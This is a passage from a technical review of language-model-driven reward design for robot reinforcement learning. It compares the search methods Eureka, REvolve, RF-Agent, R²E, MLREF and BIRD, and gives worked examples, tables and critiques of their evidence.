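The comparison is better evidence of Eureka's limits. On the selected tasks, the search from scratch ended with a worse reward than the search that began with the human-designed one, although both used the same language model, learner and fitness function. The search from scratch may have reached a local optimum among reward designs, or it may have needed more than five rounds.

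### Rewards that disagree with the human ones

Ma and colleagues also measured how closely Eureka's rewards resemble the human ones. For each Isaac Gym task, they calculated both rewards at every step of a training run on a Eureka reward, then computed the correlation between the two. Most of the Eureka rewards that beat the human ones correlated only weakly with them, and a few correlated negatively. The correlation also tended to be lower on harder tasks.

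Ma and colleagues suggest that human-designed rewards are further from optimal on hard tasks, which leaves more room for different and better designs. They also suggest that Eureka can find design principles that "run counter to human intuition". The two negatively correlated rewards they print support this idea to different degrees.

The first is the cabinet reward that scored 11.98 and has a correlation of −0.30. It includes a term $e^{20x}$, where *x* is how far the drawer is open in metres. This term is 1 for a closed drawer, about 7 at 10 cm and about 2,400 at 39 cm, where the task counts as complete. The terms for reaching and gripping the handle never exceed 1 each. An arm that holds the handle without pulling therefore earns at most 3 per step, so it earns less in 800 steps than it would in a single step with the drawer open to 39 cm. This is a sensible way to prevent the arm from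 stopping once it has gripped the handle. Because the largest values dominate a correlation, it would also make this reward look very different from one that gives the early stages more weight.

The second reward, for ShadowHand, scored 1.45 with a correlation of −0.26, and its rotation term is odd. The simulator stores an orientation as four numbers, and reversing all their signs leaves the orientation unchanged. The code multiplies each of the object's four numbers by the target's corresponding number, adds the products to get *s*, and gives a reward of $e^{-0.5\min(s,\,1-s)}$.

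| *s* | Angle from the target | Rotation term |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0° | 1.65 |
| −0.5 | 120° | 1.28 |
| 0 | 180° | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 120° | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 |

The term gives two different values for the same orientation, depending on the sign of *s*. When *s* rises from 0 to 0.5, the object gets closer to the target but the reward falls. A comment in the code gives the term's range as 0 to 1, which is wrong for negative *s*. The term is still highest at the target, so the hand can learn the task. But the negative correlation could come from this error rather than a new principle.

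A low correlation is weak evidence about the quality of human rewards. Adding a potential-based term to a reward changes its value at almost every step but leaves the best policy the same, so two equally good rewards can correlate poorly. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used a distance measure that removes such terms and compared the rewards over the states that a competent policy visits. On ten manipulation tasks, the distance from the reference rewards was about 0.2 for Eureka's rewards and 0.65 for random rewards. The tasks and the language model were different, so this doesn't contradict the 2023 correlations, but it suggests that machine-written rewards may be more like human rewards than those correlations imply. Among the searched rewards, distance from the reference had almost no relation to fitness.

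Neither result is strong evidence about whether people get stuck in local optima. A reward very different from the human one could be many edits away from it, or just one if that edit changes the dominant term.

### Comments from a person

Eureka needs a fitness function, but some goals are hard to express as one. Ma and colleagues therefore tried a variant for Humanoid in which a person's comments replaced the report. In each round, GPT-4 wrote one reward instead of 16, and the person watched the trained robot and described in ordinary language what was wrong.

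The first reward produced something like a forward squat jump. After the person asked for running, GPT-4 added terms for alternating the legs and keeping the torso upright, and the robot moved in a low "duck walk". The next version rewarded height, and the robot hopped on one foot. GPT-4 then added a penalty for uneven use of the legs but dropped the earlier penalty for a low torso. The person asked for it back, and the fifth reward restored it.

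The hopping may have come from a misspecified term. The term was supposed to reward alternating legs, but GPT-4's code rewards the difference between two joint readings at each moment. If the readings come from the legs, as the code's comment implies, a robot that keeps one leg raised gets this reward at every timestep without alternating. A numerical report would have shown a high value for this term, but the person could see that the robot was hopping.

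GPT-4 seems to have had access to more than the last reward when it deleted the penalty. Its final reply mentions the duck walk, which appeared in neither the previous reward nor the latest comment. A longer memory may help a search, but here it did not stop the model from deleting a useful penalty.

Ma and colleagues showed 20 students who had not worked on the project two videos in random order, one of the robot trained with human comments and one of the robot trained on Eureka's best reward. Fifteen preferred the first robot, although it ran more slowly, at a speed of 5.58 compared with 7.53. If the students had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. All 20 judged the same pair of videos, so the study can't establish that human comments generally lead to better gaits.

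The fitness function for Humanoid measures only forward speed. The preferred robot was about a quarter slower, so an ordinary Eureka search would have discarded its reward.

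## Searches that keep many candidates: REvolve, RF-Agent and R²E

Eureka passes one reward from each round to the next and discards the other 15. In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) call this greedy and warn that it "risks premature convergence", meaning that the search settles at a local optimum of the design. In *RF-Agent*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism and add that the language model is given too little of the search's history. In *R²E*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that Eureka can move from a good reward to a worse one, which is almost the opposite of getting stuck.

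The main evidence that reward searches get stuck at local optima is a set of curves showing the best score found so far. In Gao and colleagues' plots for ten two-handed tasks, the curves for Eureka and REvolve rise much less than RF-Agent's. But a curve can flatten for several reasons. For example, if only one rewrite in 200 improves on its parent, 80 more attempts will all fail 67% of the time, even though the search is not at a local optimum. Hazra and colleagues also report that improvement had mostly stopped by the fifth of seven rounds, including for their own method. *MLREF* describes the scores of earlier methods as oscillating severely between rounds, which wouldn't happen if the searches had settled.

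A rival search that finds a better reward with the same language model, learner and budget is stronger evidence, because it proves that a better design existed. Eureka's edits might still have been able to reach that design, however.

### REvolve: islands, crossover and human votes

REvolve addresses the shortage of starting points by having GPT-4 Turbo write 16 rewards, which it assigns at random to 13 islands. As in LIMEN, the islands develop separately and occasionally exchange members. To make a new reward, REvolve picks an island, favouring those with high average fitness, and then a parent from that island, favouring the fitter ones. Half the time it prompts the model to change one term of the parent (mutation), and otherwise to combine the best terms of two parents (crossover). For example, crossover can combine a lane-keeping term from one driving reward with a speed-keeping term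 from another.

In REvolve, a new reward joins its island if its fitness is at least the island's average. On an island with scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the average is 0.4, so a reward that scores 0.45 joins. Eureka would discard that reward if any other candidate in the same round did better. But REvolve still discards a good term if the reward containing it scores near zero, unless that reward is in the first generation, which enters without a test, or everything else on its island has failed too.

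Thirteen islands are also a lot for 16 rewards. If each reward is equally likely to go to any island, about eight of the 13 start with fewer than the two rewards a crossover needs. Seven generations produce 112 rewards, or fewer than nine per island on average, even if REvolve admits them all. On driving, crossover alone did better than mutation alone, and using both did best, but Hazra and colleagues did not compare 13 islands with a single population of the same total size.

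REvolve can also replace the fitness function with human judgement. In each generation, ten people each compared 20 pairs of videos, 30 to 40 seconds long, and chose the better behaviour or declared a tie. They also ticked boxes to say what was good or bad about it, and GPT-4 received these comments. The Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, turns the votes into a fitness score. Every policy starts at 1500. If policies *A* and *B* have ratings $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$, the expected score of *A* is

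$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\sigma_B - \sigma_A)/400}}$$

and after the vote its rating changes by $32\,(f - E_A)$, where *f* is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.

Suppose *A* has 1600 points and *B* has 1500. *A*'s expected score is then 0.64. If *A* wins, it gains 32 × 0.36, or about 11.5 points, and *B* loses the same number. If *B* wins, *A* loses more, 20.5 points, because that result was less likely. If they tie, *A* loses about 4.5. The ratings only compare policies with each other, so a rise doesn't show that a policy is good in absolute terms.

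Hazra and colleagues tested REvolve on a simulated car that had to drive for 1,000 steps, a humanoid that had to run, and a robot hand that had to open a door. They gave both REvolve and Eureka the human votes and comments, and also ran an "Auto" version of each that used a hand-written fitness function and training statistics instead. A new group of people then compared the best policies.

| Policy | Driving | Humanoid | Door |
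|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | – | – |
| REvolve | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve Auto | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka Auto | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Human-written reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

REvolve beats Eureka on every task when both receive the same kind of feedback, but its margin on the humanoid is small. With human feedback, the margin is 29 points, which implies that people would prefer REvolve's policy about 54% of the time. Switching Eureka from automatic to human feedback gained 123 points on the same task, so the feedback mattered more there than the search method. One reason may be that the hand-written fitness function gives the humanoid zero if it falls at any point in 1,000 steps. A person can distinguish a robot that runs well for 990 steps before falling from one that falls at once, but the function gives both the same score.

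The fitness function for driving has a different weakness. When Hazra and colleagues retrained on the winning rewards in a new environment with heavier traffic, REvolve's car scored 0.68, Eureka's scored 0.57 and a human driver scored 0.75. Yet REvolve's car lasted an average of 135 of 1,000 steps and Eureka's lasted 99, while the human completed all of them. The function mostly measures speed and position on the road, so repeated crashes barely lower the score.

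Both searches trained 16 policies in each of seven generations, apparently with the same language model, so their budgets were equal. But Hazra and colleagues used only two random seeds, because one generation of driving policies took about 50 hours on 16 graphics processors. The comparison also seems to have left out Eureka's restarts, which serve much the same purpose as islands.

The human-written driving reward had also received some tuning. Hazra and colleagues list 17 settings of its four weights, with fitness between 0.256 and 0.653. Equal weights scored 0.603, so tuning the weights alone raised fitness by 0.05.

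### RF-Agent: a tree of rewards

REvolve keeps old rewards but not the order in which they led to one another. RF-Agent stores every reward in a tree, where each reward is a node and its revisions are its children, so the model can see which edits helped along a path. This addresses the problem of lost history. To decide where to continue, the program uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs. It starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest score until it reaches a reward with no revisions:

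$$\text{UCT}(s) = \frac{Q(s) - Q_{\min}}{Q_{\max} - Q_{\min}} + \lambda \left( \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln (N_{\text{parent}} + 1)}{N(s)}} + v(s) \right)$$

UCT stands for "upper confidence bound for trees". The first term is the value of the branch, scaled between 0 and 1. The square root is an exploration bonus. *N*(*s*) is the number of times the search has tried the branch, so the bonus is large for a rarely tried branch and shrinks with each attempt. The weight λ starts at 0.4 and falls steadily to zero by the end of the search.

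Suppose a search with a budget of 80 policies has tried eight first drafts and then eight revisions of the best one. The best draft's branch has a value of 0.9 and a count of 8, and the second-best draft's branch has a value of 0.6 and a count of 1. The parent's count is 15, the sum of the counts for all eight drafts. Without *v*(*s*), the two branches score as follows.

| | Well-tried branch | Little-tried branch |
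|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Square root | 0.83 | 2.35 |
| Score after 16 policies (λ = 0.32) | 1.17 | 1.35 |
| Score after 60 policies (λ = 0.10) | 0.98 | 0.84 |

Unlike Eureka, the search has to choose which of the two drafts to revise. After 16 policies it revises the weaker one, but given the same choice after 60, it would return to the stronger one.

The remaining part, *v*(*s*), comes from the language model's estimate, before any revision, of how closely a reward matches what an expert would do. It helps when every early policy scores zero and the values don't distinguish the branches.

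Once a reward has revisions, its value becomes 30% of its old value plus 70% of the value of its best revision. A reward that scored 0.3 but led to one that scored 0.8 rises to 0.65, so the search can return to it despite its low score. The rule also lowers the value of rewards that scored well by luck. A reward that scored 0.8 in one fortunate training run, but whose best revision scores only 0.3, falls to 0.45.

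Each visit produces eight revisions: two that change the structure of the reward, two that change only its numbers, two that borrow terms from the best rewards elsewhere in the tree, one based on reasoning about the whole path from earlier versions, and one that must differ from the existing rewards. A budget of 80 therefore allows at most ten batches, so the search uses the selection formula only a few times.

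Gao and colleagues compared RF-Agent with Eureka and the automatic version of REvolve on seven Isaac Gym tasks. Each search used the same language model and trained 80 policies per task. The scores below are scaled so that the sparse reward is 0 and the human reward is 1, without the upper limit of 3 that Ma and colleagues used. The second pair of rows excludes the cabinet-opening task.

| Tasks | Language model | Eureka | REvolve | RF-Agent |
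|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | GPT-4o-mini | 0.63 | 0.67 | 1.70 |
| All seven | GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.03 | 2.68 |
| Without cabinet | GPT-4o-mini | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1.25 |
| Without cabinet | GPT-4o | 1.19 | 1.11 | 1.34 |

The cabinet distorts the averages because the human reward opened it only 11% of the time and the sparse reward 4%. The score is divided by the difference between these rates, 0.07, so RF-Agent's success rate of 79% becomes a score of nearly 11. The printed average of 0.67 for REvolve also looks wrong, since the seven scores in the same table average about 1.06. Without the cabinet, RF-Agent still leads, but its advantage over Eureka with the stronger model falls from 0.68 to about 0.15. The choice of language model matters about as much as the choice of search. Over all seven tasks, Eureka with GPT-4o beats RF-Agent with GPT-4o-mini.

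On ten harder tasks with two robot hands, from the collection Ma and colleagues also used, each method trained 512 policies with GPT-4o-mini. Eureka and REvolve reached less than half the human reward's success rate on placing an object in a bucket, opening a bottle and stacking blocks, while RF-Agent matched or slightly beat the human reward. With 16 candidates per round, 512 policies amount to 32 rounds of Eureka. If Gao and colleagues ran them as one search, they tested Eureka in the setting where a greedy method is weakest. The same budget would have allowed six searches of the original length, each from a different starting point.

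Methods with the same budget and model can also differ in their prompts. RF-Agent prompts the model to describe its design idea before writing the code, then to correct the description to match the finished code. Gao and colleagues tested the effect of removing these steps, using GPT-4o-mini as the model.

| Method | Ant (speed) | AllegroHand (successes) |
|---|---|---|
| RF-Agent | 6.22 | 22.52 |
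| RF-Agent without design ideas | 4.96 | 14.64 |
| REvolve | 5.16 | 18.40 |
| Eureka | 4.87 | 13.87 |

Without the written ideas, RF-Agent does barely better than Eureka and worse than REvolve. Some of this drop may occur because RF-Agent uses the ideas as a record of the search when it revises candidates in its tree. But the test does not show how well Eureka would do if its model also planned before writing code.

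The other tests suggest that the tree also helps. Replacing the selection formula with a greedy choice or a fixed order of visiting the nodes lowered the score considerably on at least one of three tasks. Using only revisions based on a single parent lowered the score by about 17% on both Ant and AllegroHand. Adding revisions that borrow from other branches reduced the loss to 7% on Ant and 3% on AllegroHand, so access to other designs seems to help even in a short search.

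Gao and colleagues also tried two new tasks, in case the model had memorised rewards for the standard ones. The ant robot had to lie on its back in one, and run to a checkpoint and return in the other. RF-Agent succeeded 73% of the time on the first task and 82% on the second, compared with 64% and 52% for Eureka.

### R²E: three roles and a shared pool

Tree search decides which reward to revise next. R²E puts more of its effort into deciding what kind of revision to request. It keeps the five best rewards found so far in a shared pool, and a new reward replaces the worst of the five if it scores higher. After a first round of 16 unrestricted drafts, the model takes on three roles, each with its own prompt:

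- **The Explorer** sees the best reward and another from the pool, and must propose a different structure.
- **The Guardian** sees only the best reward and makes cautious changes, such as rescaling terms or limiting extreme values.
- **The Evolver** combines the best reward with another from the pool and makes one to three small changes.

The Explorer makes larger edits so that the search isn't limited to small ones, the Guardian corrects badly tuned weights, and the pool preserves history that would otherwise be lost. The number of candidates from each role changes over the four remaining rounds.

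| Round | Explorer | Guardian | Evolver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Chang and colleagues illustrate the roles with a task in which two hands lift a pot by its handles. The first round scored zero. Its printed reward contains the terms

$$2\,e^{-10d} + 0.5\,e^{-2v}$$

where *d* is the pot's distance from the goal in metres and *v* is the sum of its linear and angular speeds. Suppose the pot starts half a metre below the goal. Left alone, it earns 0.5 per step for being still. If the hands raise it at half a metre per second, that falls to 0.18, while the first 10 cm of progress adds only 0.02 to the other term. A pot held at the goal would earn 2.5, so the reward is not misspecified, but leaving the pot on the table looks like a local optimum of the policy.

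The Explorer's version rewards stillness only within 20 cm of the goal. It also changes the distance term to $2e^{-5d}$, so the first 10 cm adds 0.11, and gives a bonus for upward speed while the pot is low. As with the bicycle's reward, the hands could collect this bonus repeatedly, by lifting and dropping the pot. Holding the pot at the goal earns more than this unless the pot moves at several metres per second, and the Guardian's later version caps the rewarded speed at one metre per second. Chang and colleagues report a large improvement from the Guardian's edit, which changed only constants and limits. A search that ranked the Explorer's reward only by its first score might therefore have dropped it too early.

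R²E and the methods it was compared with all used the language model Qwen3-Max, and in the main comparison each had a budget of 80 trained policies. On six Isaac Gym tasks, R²E's average score was 2.49 and Eureka's was 1.46, on the same scale as before. Without the cabinet-opening task, in which R²E's policy succeeded every time, the averages were 1.36 and 1.13. Chang and colleagues also reran REvolve and RF-Agent, and both had six-task averages between those of Eureka and R²E.

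The ablations partly support the roles. Removing any one role and giving its work to the others lowered the score on both Ant and ShadowHand, and removing the Guardian lowered the ShadowHand score sharply. A fixed mix of roles in every round scored 6.58 on Ant and 73% on a pen task, compared with 7.26 and 90% for the changing schedule. But the reported spreads come from retraining the final reward with five seeds, so they don't show how much the result would change if the search ran again, and LIMEN's repeated searches varied widely.

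The average scores on AllegroHand are also weak evidence that the roles behave differently, though Chang and colleagues take them as proof. The Explorer's rewards averaged 4.9, the Evolver's 17.7 and the Guardian's 18.8. But the Explorer did half its work in round 2, when the pool held only first drafts, while the Guardian did most of its work in the last two rounds and revised much better rewards. Even with identical prompts, the later candidates would probably have scored higher.

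The most useful test for the argument against greedy search varied the size of the pool.

| Pool size | Ant | Cabinet | AllegroHand | Pen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.86 | 0.86 | 23.27 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 7.26 | 1.00 | 23.45 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 6.78 | 0.74 | 22.77 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 5.55 | 0.76 | 21.66 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 3.84 | 0.52 | 18.16 | 0.56 |

With 16 rewards in the pool, R²E did much worse on Ant than Eureka, which scored 6.59 while keeping only one parent. A large pool lets in mediocre rewards, and the Explorer and Evolver then spend attempts on them. With a budget of 80 policies, keeping more candidates therefore helps only if the search also chooses good ones to revise.

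Chang and colleagues also varied the number and size of the rounds. Five rounds of eight candidates beat three rounds of 16 on all three tasks they tried, despite using 40 policies instead of 48. On the pen task, the success rate was 75% with five rounds and 65% with three. This supports Ma and colleagues' claim that revision helps more than drawing extra candidates, at least with R²E's pool and roles in place. Increasing the number of 16-candidate rounds from five to seven raised the pen success rate only from 90% to 92%, so R²E's gains also level off.

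### Separating terms from weights, and reusing terms

The same terms can do badly with one pair of weights and well with another, as in the two-weight table for the cube. A search may therefore reject a good set of terms because the language model's first guess at the weights was poor. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* identifies numerical tuning as a weakness of searches that rely on a language model alone, so it chooses the terms and their weights in separate steps.

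*R\** (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem in the same way. It keeps a population of rewards and evolves their structure, then tunes the parameters separately. According to *MLREF*, its crossover works on the code's syntax tree, the branching form in which a compiler represents a program, and its tuning relies on preferences between behaviours. If one recorded attempt is clearly better than another, the program can adjust the weights until the reward ranks them correctly, without training a new policy for each setting. The result depends on the quality of the preferences, however, and a reward that ranks behaviours correctly can still be hard to learn from. Li and colleagues report that R\* found better rewards than competing searches, more efficiently, and that it also beat human-designed rewards.

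*MLREF* improves a pool of named modules instead of complete rewards. Each module is a single reward term with a description and its own code. The model can add, delete, modify or rewrite modules, and the program builds each candidate reward as a weighted sum of modules from the pool. After training, the program merges the modules from all candidates that came within a set margin of the best score so far. If two modules have the same name, it keeps the version that performed better. If no candidate comes close enough, it restores the previous pool and gives the model a record of the failure.

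Keeping many candidates prevents one bad round from erasing useful terms, as can happen in Eureka. But a good new module in a candidate that scores near zero is still lost with the rest of that candidate.

*MLREF* sets the weights by combining the language model's judgement with the correlation between each module's value and the policy's performance during training. The correlation requires no extra training, but it can be misleading. A robot that learns to walk moves more than one that lies still, so its penalty for jerky motion grows as its performance improves. The correlation would then count against the penalty even if the robot needs the penalty to walk smoothly, and only the language model's judgement could keep it in the reward.

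*MLREF* reports gains of 25.2% on locomotion and 6.6% on manipulation over strong competing searches, across 17 tasks from Isaac Gym and Bi-DexHands. In these experiments, Eureka ran with its original five rounds of 16 candidates.

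## Search methods compared at equal budgets

Hazra, Gao, Chang and their colleagues each tested their own search against Eureka, with their own prompts and choice of tasks, so an improvement may come from the search or from anything else that changed with it. RF-Agent, for example, lost nearly all its lead over Eureka when Gao and colleagues removed one step from its prompts. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, which researchers at the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and the AI company Anthropic released in October 2026, runs the competing methods inside one program, BIRD (Benchmark for Iterative Reward Design). BIRD describes each method as a list of settings, such as how many candidates to write, what feedback to show the model and which candidate to keep. Methods that share a setting run the same code for it.

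### Six searches, forty policies each

The BIRD paper tests six published methods on 21 simulated tasks. Ten come from Meta-World, where a robot arm does things such as opening drawers and inserting pegs, and five are standard control tasks from Gym MuJoCo. In the four Assistax tasks, a robot arm cares for a person, for instance by feeding them or scratching an itch. In the two HumanoidBench tasks, a humanoid walks or crawls.

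The language model Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward. Each search had five rounds of eight candidates and so trained 40 policies, each for a million steps (20 million on Assistax). On each benchmark, all methods used the same learner. Each search ran ten times per task on Meta-World and MuJoCo and five times per task on the other two benchmarks.

CARD is the exception. It writes one reward per round and can reject it before training if that reward ranks stored failures above stored successes. It trained only four policies per search. The table shows how much the team changed each method's published size, in rounds × candidates.

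| Search | What guides the next round | Published | In BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | the best reward of the last round | 5 × 16 | 5 × 8 |
| REvolve | islands of rewards | 7 × 16 | 5 × 8 |
| RF-Agent | a tree of rewards | 11 × 8 | 5 × 8 |
| R\* | the best reward, plus terms from an archive | 5 × 16 | 5 × 8 |
| RDA | the reward a video judge rates highest | 5 × 4 | 5 × 8 |
| CARD | the latest reward | 3 × 1 | 5 × 1 |

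REvolve performed best on three of the four benchmarks and second to RDA on the fourth, HumanoidBench. None of the other methods consistently beat another by more than the uncertainty in the scores. This includes RF-Agent, which had clearly beaten Eureka in its own paper.

Differences in the prompts weaken REvolve's lead as evidence for islands. REvolve showed the model a short Python outline of each environment, while Eureka, RF-Agent and R\* showed it the full source code. The team had also cut REvolve from 13 islands to three, because eight candidates per round would have left most of the 13 with a single member. RF-Agent's result, by contrast, may understate the value of tree search, because five rounds let it choose a branch only four times.

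Final policies can receive different amounts of training even when the search budgets are equal. RDA starts each new policy from the best one so far, while the other five methods start from scratch. After five rounds, an RDA policy may therefore have been trained for five million steps, compared with one million for a REvolve policy.

### Four useful choices out of thirty

To find out which parts of these methods matter, the BIRD team switched on 30 design choices one at a time in Eureka, RDA and CARD, on nine tasks with five runs each. Only four clearly helped. One was the longer memory of four previous turns. The other three were:

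- **The peak checkpoint.** The search scores the policy from the point in training where it earned the most under its own reward, instead of the policy at the end.
- **Summarised feedback.** The model receives a summary of the evaluation in place of the full record.
- **Task success as fitness.** The search ranks candidates by whether their policies complete the task.

If none of the 30 choices had any effect, about one would still have appeared to help by chance, so one of the four that appeared to help may have done so by luck. None of those four involves keeping more candidates. Retaining 16 survivors, splitting the population into two islands, and choosing parents from all earlier rounds each brought no clear benefit, though nine tasks are too few to rule out small gains.

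Scoring each reward by its peak checkpoint probably helps because a policy can lose a skill later in training. If an arm learns to open the drawer by step 700,000 but can no longer do it by step 1,000,000, scoring the final policy underrates a good reward. Using the peak checkpoint improves the measurement of each reward but doesn't change how the search moves between rewards.

### ERA-U and ERA-S

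The team then searched over search methods, starting from RDA and changing one design choice, or one linked group of choices, at a time. They tested each change on four Meta-World tasks that the published methods had not already solved, and stopped after 24 configurations. The last one, ERA-U, had a success rate 0.21 higher than RDA's on those tasks (95% interval 0.11 to 0.32).

ERA-U adds five things to RDA. The model describes its design idea before writing code, as in RF-Agent. The search scores the peak checkpoint. The video judge gives two scores on a continuous scale, and it receives the simulator's state as well as the images. The search keeps its current reward unless a new one beats it. This rule makes ERA-U greedier than Eureka, which can move on to a worse reward.

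ERA-U has no access to the fitness function. ERA-S is the same method with one setting changed so that it ranks candidates by success on Meta-World and by return under the reference reward elsewhere, as Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent and R\* did in these experiments. The team did not tune it further.

The team ranked all eight methods by comparing every run of one with every run of another on the same task and converting the wins into ratings. Over the 21 tasks, ERA-S came first and ERA-U second. ERA-S was clearly ahead of REvolve, and ERA-U was clearly ahead of RDA, but the team does not claim a clear lead for ERA-U over REvolve. The order stayed the same when the four tasks used in development were excluded, so ERA-U's success is not just a result of fitting to those tasks. All eight methods reached the maximum on one task, and an older method had the highest average on seven of the other 20.

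Twenty-four configurations is a small search over designs, but each configuration ran on four tasks with three to seven repeats, for a total of about 400 reward searches and more than 10,000 trained policies, many of them stopped early. An earlier version without the changes made in the last step had scored only 0.01 above RDA. That step added the peak checkpoint, switched off early stopping and raised the budget to 40 policies all at once, so it is unclear which of the three changes produced the gain.

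Both ERA recipes also continue training from the best earlier policy, as RDA does, so some of their lead over REvolve may come from longer training. However, continuing from earlier policies was not among the four choices that clearly helped. The BIRD team present the recipes as evidence that simple choices can help a lot, and they expect a larger search to find better recipes.

### One round or many

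The BIRD team ran Eureka on the ten Meta-World tasks and compared different ways of dividing a fixed number of candidates, from a single round with no feedback to a long chain that revises one reward at a time. Ma and colleagues had made no such comparison between Eureka's five rounds and a single round of 80 rewards.

With a budget of 16 candidates, results on seven of the ten tasks were about the same however the team divided the candidates into rounds. On the other three (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up an object and placing it), a single round of 16 did worst. One of the seven, pushing an object, went slightly better with a single round, but the difference was no larger than the variation between runs. The arrangement probably made little difference on the seven tasks because the first drafts already solved most of them, leaving nothing for feedback to improve.

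With 80 candidates, feedback helps little even on the harder tasks. The table gives the difference in success rate relative to five rounds of 16 candidates, Eureka's original arrangement, with 95% intervals. The last column covers pushing, picking and placing, and peg insertion, the three tasks that still had room for improvement at this budget.

| Arrangement of 80 candidates | All ten tasks | Three hardest |
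|---|---|---|
| Ten rounds of 8 | +0.01 (−0.01 to 0.03) | +0.05 (−0.04 to 0.12) |
| One round of 80 | +0.01 (0.00 to 0.02) | +0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) |
| 40, 20, 10, 5, 5 | +0.02 (0.00 to 0.03) | +0.06 (0.01 to 0.11) |
| 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 | +0.03 (0.01 to 0.05) | +0.10 (0.03 to 0.16) |

One round of 80 candidates, in which the model gets no feedback from trained policies, did at least as well as Eureka's five rounds. Starting wide and narrowing did no better than starting narrow and widening. Each result is from the best single training run among the 80 candidates, without retraining, so it partly reflects luck, but every arrangement had the same number of chances to benefit from it.

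In the six-method comparison, too, later rounds added less and less. The BIRD team attributes this to the model spending later rounds adjusting weights instead of changing the reward's structure, since most rewards are weighted sums. In the two-weight table for the cube, this is like taking small steps from one cell. A wide first round is more like starting 80 designers at different places in the table, where most cells led to the best reward.

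CARD's results suggest that width also has diminishing returns. CARD used about a tenth of the simulation steps and did worse, but by less than the team expected from that difference in training.

The results may depend on the language model. The team tested only Claude Opus 5, which is much newer than the 2023 GPT-4, and better first drafts need less revision. They acknowledge that the model's training data may have included these public benchmarks. Chang and colleagues found a clear gain from extra rounds with R²E on three tasks, but they used a different model and a pool of earlier rewards.

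### Measuring how far the rewards moved

Any improvement from revision might come from moving the reward closer to the one the benchmark's designers wrote. To test this, the BIRD team used a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced EPIC to compare two rewards without training a policy on either.

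EPIC ignores potential-based terms and overall scale. It deals with the potential-based terms first, by converting each reward into a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here *s*, *a* and *s′* are a state, an action and the next state. The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over them. Suppose a designer adds a term with potential Φ, whose average over the random states is *m*. The four parts of the formula then change by

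$$[\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)] + [\gamma^2 m - \gamma\Phi(s')] + [\Phi(s) - \gamma m] + [\gamma m - \gamma^2 m] = 0$$

so the standard form stays as it was. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of transitions, which ignores scale, and turns it into a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for rewards that agree perfectly, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for exact opposites. Eureka's Meta-World rewards are 0.2 from the reference rewards, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.92. Random rewards are 0.65 from the reference rewards, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16.

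Over five rounds, the searches improved the trained policies, but their rewards generally did not get closer to the human reference reward. The team followed four methods on ten Meta-World tasks. Across the 40 combinations of method and task, the distance to the reference fell significantly in one and rose in ten. The average distance rose slightly for every method, by at most 0.06. On four MuJoCo tasks, Eureka's and RDA's rewards also moved further from the reference. Only CARD's came closer, mostly on two tasks where its first rewards had been little better than random.

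This suggests that many different rewards, including the reference, work about equally well, so a search can succeed without approaching the reference. But EPIC distance reveals little about whether a reward will trap the learner in a local optimum. It excludes potential-based terms, which can make learning faster or slower. Gleave and colleagues also recommend comparing rewards over a broad range of transitions, whereas the BIRD team sampled only those of a competent policy. An arm that already opens drawers never hovers beside the handle, so a reward that makes hovering attractive could look nearly identical to one that doesn't. Given these limits, a weak relation between distance and fitness is expected.

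The standard form of broad sampling evaluates a reward on random jumps between states, many of them physically impossible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a reward learned from data may give meaningless values for impossible jumps. A reward written as code is less prone to this problem.

### Refinement with the prompts matched

A May 2026 study of gridworlds, *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, first seemed to show a large advantage for revision, and then lost most of it to better controls. The study trained PPO agents under five conditions:

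- **Sparse:** only the environment's own reward for success.
- **One-shot:** a reward that the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote once.
- **Refined:** a reward that the same model revised up to three times after short training runs.
- **Hand-crafted:** a reward that people wrote, with tuned bonuses.
- **Novelty:** a general-purpose bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

The table shows percentage success rates, averaged over ten runs, on five of the nine gridworlds. In DoorKey, for example, the agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal.

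| Gridworld | Sparse | One-shot | Refined | Hand-crafted | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 | 0.1 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 | 10.4 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 | 0.0 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 | 52.3 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 | 6.1 |

Refined rewards beat hand-crafted ones on five of the nine gridworlds and lost on the other four. Their lead was wide only on KeyCorridor. On LavaGap and FourRooms, the sparse reward alone did better than any version with terms added by a person or a model.

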